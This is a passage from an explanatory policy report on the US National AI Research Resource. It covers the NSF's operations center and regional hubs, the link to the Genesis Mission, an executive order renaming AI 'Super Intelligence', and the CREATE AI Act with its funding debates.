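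The center will not buy or operate the computers that researchers use, and it will not choose which suppliers receive federal money. The task force had proposed a similar division. This division also limits conflicts of interest, because the center's two hosts could favor their own systems if it picked suppliers. The Texas center's Frontera and Vista supercomputers have already served pilot projects, and UC San Diego leads the National Research Platform, a network of shared computers that supported 15 of the pilot's classes.

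Cost may be another reason. The award is about $7 million a year, while the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure gave out $249 million across all its programs in fiscal year 2025, by Apon's figures. The award can pay for staff, software and training, but not for a national fleet of AI computers.

The operations center therefore cannot solve a computing shortage by itself. When three commercial cloud services were paused in 2025, a better portal could have directed applicants elsewhere but not replaced the lost computing. Stanzione expects much of the future supply to come from NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large supercomputing project that his center leads and NSF funds separately.

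### Regional hubs without federal computers

In the summer of 2026 NSF started a larger program on similar lines. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million to groups of universities that work with companies, charities and state or local governments. NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with no more than one for each state or multistate region. It set 4 November 2026 as the first deadline and plans to accept proposals every year.

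Each group must find all the money for its computers, cloud services, data and software. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff, faculty training and new teaching materials. The hubs must also plan how to share resources and experience with NAIRR, and NSF encourages them to offer their teaching materials through it.

When NSF announced the program on 4 August, it presented the hubs as a response to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published in July. The administration wants industry and philanthropy to do more to fund research.

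The hubs could supply far more computing than NSF could buy with $100 million, but they could also reinforce the inequality that NSF hopes to reduce. Applicants must show that they already have the necessary resources or are acquiring them, which is easier in a state with rich universities, a large technology industry or a willing legislature. NSF asks every applicant to explain how smaller institutions and community colleges will benefit. It also offers planning grants to groups that need more time, though these grants do not provide the computers.

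### The link to the Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national program led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI-driven experiments.

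NSF joined the effort in July 2026. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* offered the agency's experience in AI research, computing, data and workforce training. Atkins has since said the operations center is "specifically aligned" with the mission because it gives researchers across the country access to computing, data and training.

NSF designed the center before the Genesis Mission existed, publishing the call for proposals almost three months before Trump's order. The Genesis Mission is built around the national laboratories, while NAIRR mainly serves universities, including their students. The two programs could still share machines and data, especially since the Department of Energy is a partner in NAIRR. So far, public descriptions of the link are mostly about common aims, and neither Stone nor Atkins announced a transfer of money or computing time from the mission to NAIRR.

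### "Super intelligence" and NAIRR's name

On 29 September 2026, four weeks after San Diego announced its award, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers everything that US law already defines as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field.

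That definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on government websites in early December. The Department of Energy, for instance, announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed under its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

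NSF has partly adopted the term. It retitled its main AI page *Super Intelligence* and told readers that it was updating its communications as the order directed. NSF now writes there that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". In early October, however, the page's menu still listed the "National AI Research Resource Pilot". The order does not cover statutory documents. NSF could use a different name on its website, but only Congress can change the name "National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource" in the 2020 Act.

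## The CREATE AI Act and the question of money

The 2020 Act defines NAIRR, but no law requires the government to build it. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act) would do so. Members of both parties have sponsored it since 2023, and committees in both chambers have approved versions of it, but it has not become law. The current House bill authorizes no money, so NAIRR could still depend on donors even if the bill passed.

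### What the bill would set up

The House version, the US Congress's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), would give NSF's director a year to establish NAIRR. Two of the bill's four purposes for NAIRR, innovation and research capacity, match the task force's goals. The other two are better access for researchers and students, and support for testing AI systems developed and used in the United States. The bill mentions diversity only in its opening findings, which say the field lacks it because so few people have access to computing and data.

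The bill divides responsibility for NAIRR among four bodies:

- A steering subcommittee of federal officials would approve the operating plan, review the budget, help select suppliers and publish a yearly progress report. The director of OSTP, the White House science office, would chair it and pick its members.
- A program management office at NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would oversee daily work. It would choose an operator by competition, assess it every year and replace it if it did badly.
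- The operator, a nongovernmental organization or group of organizations, would run the portal, coordinate suppliers and train users.
- Advisory committees would include people from government, companies, universities and public interest groups.

NSF has already built much of this without the bill, including a management office and the operations center in San Diego. The bill predates the center and does not settle whether the center could become the operator. That could matter because the bill calls for a nongovernmental organization as operator, and the center belongs to a state university. The bill also would not protect NAIRR from a change of president, because the OSTP director, whom the president appoints, could replace members of the steering subcommittee at least once a year.

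The bill's rules on who may apply are close to the pilot's. They cover US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded research centers, as well as small businesses that have received federal funding. NSF and OSTP could add other groups. People who work for foreign governments listed in US defense law could not use NAIRR. The bill would also let NAIRR charge fees, which the pilot does not do, as long as it kept a free tier.

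NAIRR would have to offer at least several kinds of computing, including commercial clouds, along with access to AI models, datasets, training, and testbeds where researchers can measure how AI systems perform. But this requirement is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NSF could legally offer less if Congress provided no money.

### The priority for safety research

NSF chose to prioritize safety research in the pilot's first call. The bill would require a similar preference. NAIRR's managers would have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, reducing risk or trustworthiness, and give those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. They would also have to review applications and audit research on most of the same grounds.

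NSF could meet this requirement without supporting any more safety research than it does now. The bill does not specify the percentage, and its list of favored subjects ends with any other topic that shows a project to be in the public interest, so a project on crop disease could qualify. The bill also would not require the yearly report to give the share of computing that went to safety, a figure missing from the pilot's public record.

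### From the first bill to the 29–0 vote

Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker and Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds sponsored the first version of the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 5077. The House science committee approved it on 11 September 2024, along with eight other AI bills. A Senate committee approved the Senate version, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended.

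Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the House bill as H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new difficulties under the Trump administration. It has nevertheless attracted 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats and nine Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. The same four senators introduced their new version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026.

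On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 to 0. Obernolte first revised the text, making what the committee described as "conforming and technical changes". Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another.

The committee vote was unanimous, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

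### Two larger bills

Obernolte has also included NAIRR in two broader proposals. On 27 April 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including one to establish NAIRR, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The House referred it to seven committees, which tends to slow a bill.

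The other is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Its section on NAIRR closely follows H.R. 2385, with some changes that matter to applicants. Companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees could use NAIRR even if they had never had a federal grant. NAIRR could not rely on a single cloud provider. The priority for safety research would cover only "safety and security", so a privacy study such as Hubble might have to qualify as work in the public interest instead. Like H.R. 2385, the draft permits private donations to NAIRR but authorizes no sum for it.

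The draft would also block many state AI laws for three years, which is far more divisive than anything in the CREATE AI Act. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, reported that the House Democrats' AI commission did not support the draft as written and that some Republicans feared it would hold back innovation. A large package may get more attention from party leaders than a small research bill, but the separate bill looks safer because NAIRR would not depend on settling the dispute over state laws.

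### How the sums compare

H.R. 2385's funding section is a single sentence that allows NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from the private sector. Elsewhere the bill lets federal agencies contribute resources or money but does not require them to.

The CREATE AI Act left out a funding amount for political reasons. In early 2025 Obernolte said colleagues had feared taxpayers would have to pay for the computing, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*. He was trying to persuade them that donors would supply most of the computing and data, and that the government would provide only a framework for managing it.

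By contrast, his bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, into law would authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032. The committee approved that bill on the same day as H.R. 2385. He called even that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

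| Item | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's plan for a full NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | About $433 million |
| All awards by NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, fiscal 2025 | $249 million | $249 million |
| Operations center | Up to $35 million over five years | $7 million |
| Private pledges to the pilot with a stated value | About $57 million | Periods differ |
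| H.R. 2385 | No sum authorized | None |

The first and third rows cover different things, since only the task force's estimate includes computers and data. Still, the task force's plan would cost about 1.7 times as much each year as everything the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure awarded in fiscal 2025. The private pledges equal about 2 percent of the plan's total cost.

The pilot's record does not support Obernolte's confidence in donors. The first 35 projects all ran on publicly funded systems, and three commercial cloud services were paused in September 2025. Donations could sustain a program of the pilot's size with help from existing federal supercomputers, but they seem unlikely to pay for the system the task force designed.

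NSF's budget has also been uncertain. The agency received $9.06 billion in fiscal 2025, according to George Mason University's figures. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting its main research account by 58.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress refused and kept the agency's funding at about the previous level. The administration then asked for $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, a cut of 54.7 percent, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*.

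These are totals for the whole agency and do not show how much NSF spends on NAIRR. Paying for all of the task force's plan for a full NAIRR would take about 5 percent of NSF's 2025 budget but 11 percent of the budget proposed for 2027. The task force expected other agencies to share the cost, which would lower both figures.

### The case for a full NAIRR, and the doubts

The sponsors mainly argue that advanced research should not be limited to large companies. Obernolte told the committee that as the cost of training models rises, such work might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies". Booker made the same point when the senators reintroduced their bill, and Young added that the United States could not let China take the lead, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Heinrich stressed access for American workers and safeguards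 against harm.

IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, and the Information Technology Industry Council endorsed the House version of the CREATE AI Act. Two other industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, backed the Senate version. TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said in a release from the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) that NAIRR would help students and researchers build safe and trustworthy AI.

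That support fits poorly with the sponsors' main argument, which is that the program would stop a few companies from dominating AI research. Under the House bill, the program would rely on companies to donate much of what it offers. AI Now Institute and Data & Society warned of this dependence on large companies in 2021. Public money would reduce it, but would also revive the worries about cost that the donations clause was meant to ease.

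A full NAIRR might also duplicate computing that the government already funds. NSF and the Department of Energy run supercomputers for scientists, the Genesis Mission is building a platform around the national laboratories, and NSF's regional hubs will have their own computers. Researchers can also use grant money to rent commercial clouds. The bill partly addresses this concern because the steering subcommittee would look for existing resources to connect before NAIRR acquired new ones, and Foushee's amendment should make those resources easier to combine. But connecting systems does not add computing time, and if the existing ones are already full, NAIRR would overlap with them less than it appears to.

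Researchers may also need skilled people more than they need computing power. The pilot expects applicants to have their own funding, and some who answered its first survey wanted guidance on how to use AI at all. If NSF cut research grants to pay for a full NAIRR, there could be fewer people able to use the added computers.

Computing still limits some kinds of work. The Utah group had to leave larger models out of its safety tests, and the Hubble team had to train its models from scratch. More staff could not have substituted for the computing these projects needed. The case for public spending is therefore strongest for large experiments like these, together with the training and technical support the bill already requires, and weaker for small projects that could run on a university's own machines.

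### What NSF can do without the Act

When the House committee considered the bill in 2024, its chairman, Frank Lucas, argued that authorizing NAIRR would ensure that the pilot's research could continue (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*). The research has continued without the Act. NSF has extended the pilot past its planned end, rewritten its goals and signed a five-year agreement for the operations center. It can keep recruiting partners and paying for NAIRR from its general budget.

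Congress could also give NAIRR dedicated funding without passing the Act. In fiscal 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which no statute had established. An authorization does, however, make an appropriation easier to defend.

At present NSF can shrink NAIRR, let the operations center's agreement expire or drop safety as a priority without asking Congress. The Act would require NSF to maintain the program, report on it publicly every year, submit it to independent assessment and reserve some computing for the favored subjects. A future administration would need Congress to change the law before it could close NAIRR outright.

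Even if H.R. 2385 becomes law, Congress could still underfund the program, because the bill does not appropriate any money. The task force's design depends on six-year awards to suppliers. Universities would have to hire staff and prepare buildings relying on those awards, and few would do so if the funds might disappear in the next budget. Only regular appropriations could assure them that the money would continue.
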